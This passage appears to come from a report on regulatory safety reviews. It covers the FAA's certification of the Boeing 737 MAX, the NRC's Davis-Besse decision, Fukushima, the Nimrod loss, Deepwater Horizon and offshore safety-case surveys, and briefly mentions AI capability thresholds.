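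In the next nine months the NRC hired 72 people and lost 357. Its *Status Report* for January to March 2026 explains that the agency had begun to count temporary employees too, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They may also make recruitment look stronger than it was, because 55 of the 72 hires came between April and June, when about 50 summer interns started work. The NRC projected that it would use about 2,450 staff-years in fiscal 2026, compared with a budget of 2,802 and about 2,814 the year before.

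Meanwhile, reactor operators submitted 358 amendment requests in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from 228 in the same months a year earlier. Staff completed 244 reviews, up from 201, even though a government shutdown interrupted their work for 43 days. The number of open requests still rose from 192 to 310.

To speed up reviews, NRC staff have since October 2025 concentrated on the parts of a request that matter most to safety and relied more on precedent for the rest. The higher output could mean that they used to spend too long on trivial matters or that they now miss more problems, and the timeliness figures would be equally good in either case.

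Inspection findings are just as hard to interpret. Inspectors reported 489 findings at US reactors in 2024 and 299 in 2025. Plants may have improved, but the shutdown also prevented some inspections. In April 2026 the agency changed its criteria for documenting the least serious problems, so later counts will be hard to compare with these.

Reviewing an entirely new reactor takes far more work than reviewing an amendment. For a planned four-reactor plant in Texas, the NRC projected that the safety and environmental reviews of the construction permit would cost $10.4 million. At its 2025 rate of $318 an hour, that is about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year.

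Those people also need the right experience. The inspector general found that 15 people had served as branch chief in the spent fuel division in about 13 months. New chiefs often had no background in the field they supervised, and their staff had to teach them. The auditors warned that such chiefs may take longer to approve reviewers' questions to applicants because they may not understand the reasons for them.

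## Accident inquiries in aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

An accident inquiry can sometimes establish that a particular approval was a mistake, which counts of approvals and refusals can't do. Few approvals have had as much scrutiny as the FAA's 2017 certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a flight-control function that Boeing had designed and assessed, and that the FAA had accepted, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

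### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the flight control computer. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements at high speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

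The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a false reading triggered MCAS in both accidents. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought to bring the nose back up. They could have stopped it with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know they had been used.

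### How the hazard rating depended on the pilots

Boeing's safety assessment treated a malfunction of MCAS as "hazardous", with a limit of one in 10 million, in a range of flight conditions that the aircraft would seldom enter. It then took credit for how seldom that would be:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The first figure is the assumed chance that the aircraft is flying in those conditions. The second is the failure probability this allows for the system itself. With the credit, a sensor that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would easily meet the limit, but without it the sensor would miss by a factor of 100. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team called the credit a non-standard way of showing compliance. It thought the one-in-1,000 figure, from FAA flight-test guidance, was meant for choosing which tests to fly. The credit also makes sense only if a malfunction is harmless outside those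 conditions, and both accidents began shortly after take-off.

The assessment relied on the pilots too. FAA guidance told test pilots to delay their response to a malfunction, often allowing one second to recognise it and three to react. Boeing used the total of four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so by the time the pilots responded it would have moved

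0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought they could easily overcome.

The review team found no studies that supported the four-second response time. The three-second part goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the problem. Test pilots know what is about to fail, which can shorten their response. Manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was shorter than the standard one second.

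Boeing had its own evidence that the assumption mattered. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016, after making MCAS more powerful, and concluded that the failure would be catastrophic if the pilots took more than 10 seconds to react. Since no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, Boeing would have had to redesign MCAS, which one bad sensor could trigger, unless pilots always reacted in time.

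Two further assumptions led Boeing to underestimate the problem. It concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. It also gave too little weight to the other effects of a bad sensor. The same false reading that triggered MCAS set off several other warnings, which could easily distract a crew from noticing that the stabiliser was moving.

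### The change that did not reopen the assessment

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the change through successive versions of the software requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the system safety assessment after Revision C because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

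For similar reasons, Boeing did not update another analysis when it introduced MCAS. That analysis covered combinations of failures across the whole aircraft, including the loss of one angle sensor together with a false reading from the other, which Boeing had already rated catastrophic. The review team objected that covering the worst case is not enough. A single false reading was nominally less severe, but with MCAS installed it had effects that nobody had worked through.

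Under 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor licensee that makes a change without review must at least record why no review was needed. The review team spent two weeks going through documents held by Boeing and saw no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. It warned that its findings were only as complete as the information it received. The inspector general later found the 2016 hazard assessment, which Boeing had not submitted to the FAA.

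### What the FAA knew and what it had delegated

Boeing officials decided at an internal meeting in June 2013 to present MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim system rather than as something new, to avoid prompting the FAA to require more pilot training. Southwest Airlines, an important customer, did not want its 737 pilots to need simulator sessions for the MAX. The inspector general found that because Boeing presented MCAS this way, it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*.

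Some FAA staff knew about the later change to MCAS, but the people deciding whether the system was safe had not been told. The agency's test pilots flew the aircraft in 2016 and knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. The Columbian reported that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the increase in power, and neither did the official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had mentioned the expansion in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its significance, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

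The written record would not have helped FAA reviewers much. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the summary left out important assumptions about the pilots. FAA staff did not analyse MCAS in detail until after the first crash. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Their report was still with FAA managers when the second aircraft crashed.

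Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing's certification plans set out how it would show compliance in each area. By late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans to the company's authorised representatives. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated them on the recommendation of the engineer who did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

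The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people.

### Where the inquiries disagree about delegation

The accident investigators mostly reconstructed the flights. Indonesia published its final report in October 2019, and Ethiopia published an interim report in March 2020. They found causes unrelated to the FAA's review of the design. For example, the faulty Lion Air sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic had installed the day before the crash. In the United States, the NTSB recommended better flight testing for systems like MCAS, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

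The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the MAX's certification, not the accidents themselves. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on the MAX. They concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, which lets a modified aircraft keep some older requirements, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. They wrote that, with adequate FAA engagement, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". They blamed the FAA's limited knowledge of MCAS and involvement with it, and believed that greater involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

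The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took a harsher view of the FAA's relationship with Boeing. They investigated for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and attributed it to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Committee Republicans called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two senior Republicans had already said the FAA followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)).

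The inspector general's first report, Department of Transportation OIG (2020), was a timeline with no recommendations. The OIG's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it faulted both the structure of delegation and the FAA's supervision, because the arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. It cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance without leaving enough time to review the work.

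The evidence fits the international team's position fairly well, though that position is less reassuring than it sounds. If the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the MCAS documents, an engineer with the same scattered papers and the same workload might have approved them anyway. Understanding the system mattered more than who approved the documents, but delegation made it harder for the FAA to get that understanding. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, then used Boeing's answer to decide what it could safely delegate to the company. Boeing's representatives might have warned the FAA, but company procedures required them to try to resolve problems internally before going to the FAA's engineers.

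### How the FAA and Boeing replied

The Transportation Department's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, responded to the 2020 timeline by blaming poor communication. He wrote that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers". That is true, but this reliance is also the weakness, since Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound routine. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit. Two are still open in the inspector general's listing, including the one to update the changed-product rule.

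Boeing said it had cooperated fully with the inspector general, was committed to transparency and had made substantial changes (The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*). In 2021 it said it was also introducing a company-wide safety management system (Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The FAA's own review of the aircraft (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as safety issues.

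While the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. If the staff were right, the tests of Boeing's assumption about pilot reaction time were not fully independent of Boeing.

### Delegated powers and the production cap since 2019

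After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. They are separate from the delegated findings on the design itself, where the FAA missed the danger of MCAS.

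From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA returned full authority to Boeing. It explained that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Regulators seldom compare delegated and retained checks on the same product, and this comparison is better evidence than a general statement of confidence. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and checking that each aircraft matches its design would not reveal a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

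The FAA also imposed a limit that Boeing had not proposed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, exposing widespread quality problems at Boeing. The FAA then capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) called the cap unprecedented in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. The FAA raised it to 42 in 2025 and agreed to 47 in May 2026. A production cap gives a company a strong incentive to satisfy the regulator, because the company loses sales every month until it does.

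By 2026 Boeing was proposing the limits again. Stephanie Pope, head of its commercial aircraft unit, said the company used its own safety management system and risk assessment to judge when it was ready for the next production rate. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the May increase as Boeing's decision, which the agency backed. Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In the autumn of 2026 a shortage of wings was slowing its efforts to stabilise production at 47 (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*), so its own factories seemed to be limiting output at least as much as the FAA was.

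Bedford said that Boeing was "doing much better". The main support for this is the FAA's own findings, but an earlier inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*). In October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. That approval triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

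### How far one failure generalises

The MAX case alone proves that a regulator can approve a dangerous design even when it and the manufacturer follow the accepted process. Investigators who disagree about the blame still agree that Boeing and the FAA largely followed that process. The House staff went further and argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months showed the regulatory system to be "fundamentally flawed". The crashes do reveal a serious gap in the system, but not how often it lets other dangerous designs through. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

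To judge how dangerous a weakness is, a regulator would also need to know about the cases in which nothing went wrong. If, hypothetically, manufacturers left a safety assessment out of date in 50 projects and one of the aircraft crashed, investigators would find the outdated assessment and rightly criticise it. They would not learn about the other 49, so they couldn't tell whether the practice leads to disaster in one project out of two or one out of 50. Boeing used the same basic assumptions about pilots on its other models, but the inquiries into the MAX did not test how well those assumptions worked on those models.

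The low accident rate does not prove that the reviews were good either. A flawed design can fly for years before a sensor failure exposes the flaw, and a good crew can save an aircraft that the regulator should never have approved. Accident statistics would count the Lion Air flight on the day before the crash as safe because its crew landed the aircraft.

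## Accident inquiries in nuclear power, offshore drilling and military flying

The FAA approved the 737 MAX without understanding how MCAS had changed. In 2001, by contrast, NRC staff suspected a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down, but then let it keep running. Inquiries into three later disasters, on an RAF Nimrod in 2006, on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 and at Fukushima in 2011, found that reviews had failed in other ways.

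### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the top of the reactor vessel. If such a crack goes all the way round, the pressure inside can shoot the nozzle out and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 US reactors of the same general type. It asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why the inspections could safely wait.

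FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, proposed to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, arguing that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had been good enough. NRC staff were not convinced. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and FirstEnergy's photographs of its reactor head were too poor to settle the matter. By mid-November 2001, Davis-Besse was the only plant whose operator was still resisting. Staff drafted a shutdown order, the agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the order went to the Commissioners on November 21.

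About a week later the staff dropped the order. The NRC's inspector general investigated why and issued a report in December 2002, which *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces. A senior NRC manager had called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, to run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and to have an operator ready to start the emergency cooling. Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer. In a first vote, three of them chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager running the meeting then held a second vote, on whether a nozzle was likely to come out before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was not, and the agency accepted the offer.

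The NRC may act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, and the draft order relied on that standard. By the second vote, staff were asking whether they expected an accident within 11 weeks. This was a much easier test for the company, because staff could lack assurance that a reactor was safe without expecting an accident that soon. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had in effect required absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called this a Catch-22, because staff could get the proof only by shutting the plant down.

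The staff also could not justify their deadline of December 31. They had picked it to give plants five months to arrange inspections with scarce equipment, not because of any calculation about cracks. One Commissioner's assistant complained that they "didn't make a case for saying why January 5th was worse than December 31st". The staff then spent their effort defending the date instead of making their real argument, that nobody knew the condition of the nozzles. A regulator enforcing an AI capability threshold could likewise be asked why a model scoring just above it is worse than one scoring just below.

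Some officials also worried about having to defend the order in court. That worry was probably unnecessary, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the director of the NRC's reactor office that he would shut the plant down voluntarily if the staff remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

### The risk estimate behind the delay

NRC staff estimated that a nozzle failure would cause a loss of coolant once in 50 years of operation, and that such a loss would damage the core about once in 370 cases. The added risk was therefore

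0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The seven-week delay lasted about 13 percent of a year, so it added a risk of roughly 7 in a million. The NRC put the added risk at 5 in a million, which was still ten times the level suggested in its guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical specifications. The annual figure was also more than five times the increase at which the NRC would generally refuse a permanent licence change. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and that the agency had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed that they had used this estimate, although it was the one in the NRC's written explanation.

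The NRC had no guidance specifically for shutdown decisions, so staff used its guidance for licence changes, which set out five safety principles. In September they thought that running past December without an inspection would satisfy only one principle, compliance with the existing inspection rules. They considered the risk close to unacceptable and the estimate of it highly uncertain. At the end of November they again thought that only one principle would definitely be met, but this time it was the principle that any increase in risk must be small.

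The new shutdown date may account for some of this change. But the staff kept no record of the meeting where they voted, and the agency did not write down its reasons until a year later. GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable. Its consultants thought the estimate had questionable value because the uncertainty was so large, and they criticised the calculation for leaving out corrosion.

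### The corrosion under the leak limit

When Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002, workers found cracks in five nozzles, much as the NRC had predicted. In March they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor head. Boric acid in water leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

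There had been signs of this for years. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times because boric acid kept collecting in them. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor head. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant.

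The plant had also stayed within the numerical leak limit in its technical specifications, which allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak behind the cavity was about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. The specifications prohibited any leak from the reactor vessel itself, but the plant's measurements were too imprecise to reveal one this small. The NRC had set the one-gallon limit in 1973 using the best technology then available, so the limit was based more on what operators could measure than on what could damage the vessel.

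In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected most of the inspector general's findings on behalf of a unanimous Commission. He pointed out that the bulletin had always let operators justify a later date, and that the staff had predicted the cracks correctly. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the staff over corrosion they had not known about. But he accepted that they should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising. The NRC had thought one person would only stand by to start the emergency cooling, while the company planned to give the job to someone with other duties.

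Meserve was right about the cracks, but that doesn't make up for the missing analysis. The corrosion should also have been less of a surprise, because the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor components. The inspector general thought the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve denied this, and GAO found no records that supported or refuted either account.

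FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (Department of Justice, 2006) describes an agreement in which the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. Prosecutors alleged that its engineers had claimed they could inspect parts of the reactor head that they could not. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million, its largest fine up to then (NRC, 2006). The false statements made the staff's job harder, but the staff had found the company's evidence inadequate without knowing that some of it was false, and they would not have needed to detect the lie if they had kept to that judgement.

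A task force made 51 recommendations for the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC now requires more thorough examinations of reactor heads. GAO also wanted a defined process for shutdown decisions, including how much weight to give each factor. The NRC at first replied that it had enough guidance, but later adopted a procedure that responds to this recommendation. The NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020) tells staff to document the evidence, assumptions and reasons for a decision. It also warns managers against favouring the status quo. It assigns no weights, because the agency thinks the inputs differ too much from case to case to combine by formula. That seems reasonable, and a written record would at least have shown why staff changed their minds in November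 2001.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimates

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Its operator, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. TEPCO had calculated that height in 2002 with a method published by Japan's society of civil engineers, and the regulator had accepted it.

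In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tried the more pessimistic assumption of an earthquake off Fukushima like the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had caused a devastating tsunami farther north. They calculated a tsunami height of about 15.7 metres. The result reached a vice president, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), but the company did not strengthen the plant. After the disaster a TEPCO official, Junichi Matsumoto, said the figure came from "an extreme simulation" and that the company had seen no need to release it.

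TEPCO did give the regulator another new estimate in September 2009, of 8.7 to 9.2 metres. It said that a tsunami of this height could hit the plant's water intakes but would not move inland. The ground around the four reactors that later suffered the worst damage was about 10 metres above sea level, so a 9-metre tsunami would threaten the pumps on the shore, while one of 15.7 metres, the estimate TEPCO had not yet disclosed, would also reach the buildings that housed most of the emergency power equipment. The regulator had therefore seen the estimate that called for modest improvements and not the one that might have required a major rebuild. TEPCO disclosed the higher figure in a 30- or 40-minute meeting on March 7, 2011, four days before the earthquake.

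The regulator had reason to ask for it sooner. In June 2009 a government tsunami expert, Yukinobu Okamura, told a regulatory panel that it was ignoring new evidence about the Jogan tsunami of 869. That tsunami flooded an area of the Sendai Plain, north of the plant, comparable to the area flooded in 2011, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

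TEPCO was not alone in underestimating the hazard. The Japanese government's 2005 hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 for earthquakes off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and the size of an earthquake, measured by its seismic moment, rises by a factor of 10^1.5 with each whole step. Compared with the top of the map's range, the 2011 earthquake was larger by a factor of

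10^(1.5 × (9.0 − 8.0)) ≈ 32

Government seismologists had divided the region into zones and did not consider an earthquake that broke through several at once. Two studies after the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had suggested that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another, but Japanese disaster planners do not appear to have taken them into account.

This makes TEPCO's scepticism about its 2008 figure easier to understand, but it does not justify keeping the figure from the regulator. A plant could also survive without anyone predicting the earthquake correctly. A 13-metre tsunami struck the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was about 80 kilometres from the epicentre, roughly half as far as Fukushima Daiichi. The main part of the plant stood higher than the tsunami, and all three reactors shut down safely.

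NAIIC, the independent commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the Fukushima accident, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In 2012 Japan abolished the old regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new authority can make existing plants meet new safety standards, so an operator can no longer rely indefinitely on a figure that the regulator accepted years ago.

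### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned an inquiry from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. There was no outside regulator. The ministry operated the aircraft, helped to write the argument for its safety and accepted the result.

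The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It still missed the fire risk. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left many hazards unresolved, that the ministry's team had failed to notice and that QinetiQ had endorsed work it had not properly checked. He traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He wrote that this belief had turned the safety case into a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

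A 30-year record sounds like strong evidence, but it says little about rare disasters. Suppose that a fleet of 30 aircraft each flew 400 hours a year for 30 years without a fatal fire (these figures are invented). That makes 360,000 flight hours. By the same rule that applied to the 787's battery cells, the true rate of fatal fires could still be as high as

3 ÷ 360,000 = 1 in 120,000 flight hours

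The fleet flies 12,000 hours a year, so its clean record would be consistent with losing one aircraft to fire every ten years. The record is even weaker evidence of safety if the aircraft has changed. The RAF gave the Nimrod air-to-air refuelling only in the 1980s, so its earlier flights were no evidence that refuelling in flight was safe.

Haddon-Cave was confident that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that claim, though investigators did find the hazard in the aircraft's design once they looked for it. He wanted to keep safety cases and improve them. In a later speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (UK Judiciary), he also pointed to the reorganisation and funding cuts that had distracted the ministry while BAE was preparing the safety case. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the December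 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*. They included a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness, which separated the people who judge an aircraft's safety from those who need it to fly.

### Deepwater Horizon and the missing safety case

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved BP's exploration plan, spill response plan and applications for drilling permits, but the United States did not require offshore operators to have a safety case.

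The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in January 2011 that BP's response plan for the Gulf listed walruses, which do not live there, among the animals at risk, and named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. Probably no one at the MMS had read the plan closely.

In the last days before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP repeatedly changed its procedure for temporarily sealing the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved a version on April 16. Under this procedure, the crew replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater before setting an upper cement plug, so the well's safety depended heavily on the cement at the bottom. The crew tested whether that cement was holding but explained away readings that should have alarmed them. MMS rules did not require the test or include criteria for interpreting it. The presidential commission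 on the spill found that the agency lacked the resources and technical expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. The MMS also collected the government's oil revenues, which gave it a reason to avoid delaying drilling.

The commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. This would have required BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, to explain how they would prevent a blowout, and it would have given the regulator a stronger basis for questioning late changes. But in August 2009 the Montara well had blown out off Australia, where rigs already needed safety cases. Officials had approved that well's design under a separate procedure, and the Montara inquiry criticised their review too.

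The MMS would probably have struggled to judge a safety case with the staff it had. Britain's requirement for an independent well examiner seems more directly relevant to Macondo than the safety case itself. After the spill, the US government moved safety regulation and revenue collection into separate agencies. New rules made the pressure test and safety management programmes compulsory, and required a professional engineer to certify a well's casing and cementing. Companies still did not have to submit a safety case for acceptance.

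### Where a regulator's challenge caught a hazard

The NRC's 2001 bulletin is a good example of a successful challenge. By mid-November, six of the 12 reactors most at risk had reported inspection results, and four of those six had small cracks running around their nozzles. The operators had found the cracks before they could grow into an immediate danger.

The bulletin probably also prevented an accident at Davis-Besse. GAO reported a preliminary NRC estimate that the damaged reactor head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after February 16, 2002. After the 2000 refuelling, FirstEnergy restarted the plant without removing all the boric acid from the head. If it had done the same in 2002, the head would probably have failed before the next refuelling, about two years later.

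The NRC was right to insist on the inspection and lucky that the delay did no harm. FirstEnergy's original date of March 30 was only about two and a half weeks before the earliest date the agency thought the head could fail. NRC staff were also looking for cracks, not corrosion. Requiring an inspection can reveal a hazard that nobody suspected and that a risk calculation would therefore usually omit.

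By 2004 the NRC had issued only one order to shut down an operating power reactor in its 28-year history, according to GAO. It issued that order in 1987, after discovering control-room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC had direct evidence of the danger there, whereas at Davis-Besse its staff had to infer the condition of the nozzles from what other operators had found.

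## Surveys, accident statistics and experiments on safety cases

Unlike accident inquiries, surveys and accident statistics can cover a whole industry. Both exist for Britain's offshore industry, which has operated under safety cases for more than 30 years. A few researchers have also tested how reliably people can judge a safety argument.

### What the industry told HSE

HSE must review the 2015 offshore regulations at least every five years, and first did so in 2019. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) describes the three online surveys HSE ran that summer. Counting partial responses, 27 people answered the survey for operators, 17 answered the one for workers' safety representatives, and 14 answered the one for HSE's inspectors. HSE then explored the answers in workshops and interviews.

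| Statement | Operators' survey: agreed | Safety representatives: agreed | HSE inspectors: agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore | 20 of 21 | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| The 2015 regulations maintained high levels of protection for workers | 14 of 21 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 14 |
| The 2015 regulations further enhanced the safety and environmental regime | 6 of 21 | 7 of 15 | 10 of 14 |

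Only one of the 49 people who responded to the first statement disagreed with it. This person, from a large operator, thought a company controls its hazards through its whole safety management system, "not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this view little weight because nobody else gave a similar reply.

But many people made a closely related complaint, that safety cases are too long. Operators told the workshops that the cases kept growing, that some had passed 1,000 pages, and that their length discouraged workers from reading them. One safety representative called them "almost impenetrable" for workers. An operator complained that a longer case is harder to use and takes resources away from real safety improvements. The complaint is more credible because it also came from safety representatives, who don't share the operators' financial reason to want less paperwork.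 An unread case is also hard to comply with. In an inspection summary, HSE (2025) listed failures to comply with the safety case, particularly late in an installation's life.

Between 2015 and 2018 operators moved 320 installations to the new rules, at an estimated one-off cost of about £43 million (range £17 million to £68 million), or roughly £130,000 each. HSE had forecast £66 million for 386 installations. These figures cover only the change from one version of the regime to the next. HSE and the industry agreed that it was too early to measure the continuing costs, and left them to a later review.

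HSE's main report on the exercise, published in 2020 as *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, recommended keeping the regulations and called the evidence that they were still the most effective approach "strong". That overstates the strength of evidence from a survey of this kind.

HSE sent operators the survey link through their trade associations. By HSE's count, 72 companies had moved to the new rules. Of these, 18 identified themselves in the responses, so the views of the other three-quarters are unknown. Respondents also had a stake in the result, because the industry had helped to design the system and the inspectors worked for the agency that ran it. A panel of HSE inspectors helped to write the questions and interpret the answers, and some panel members also answered the survey.

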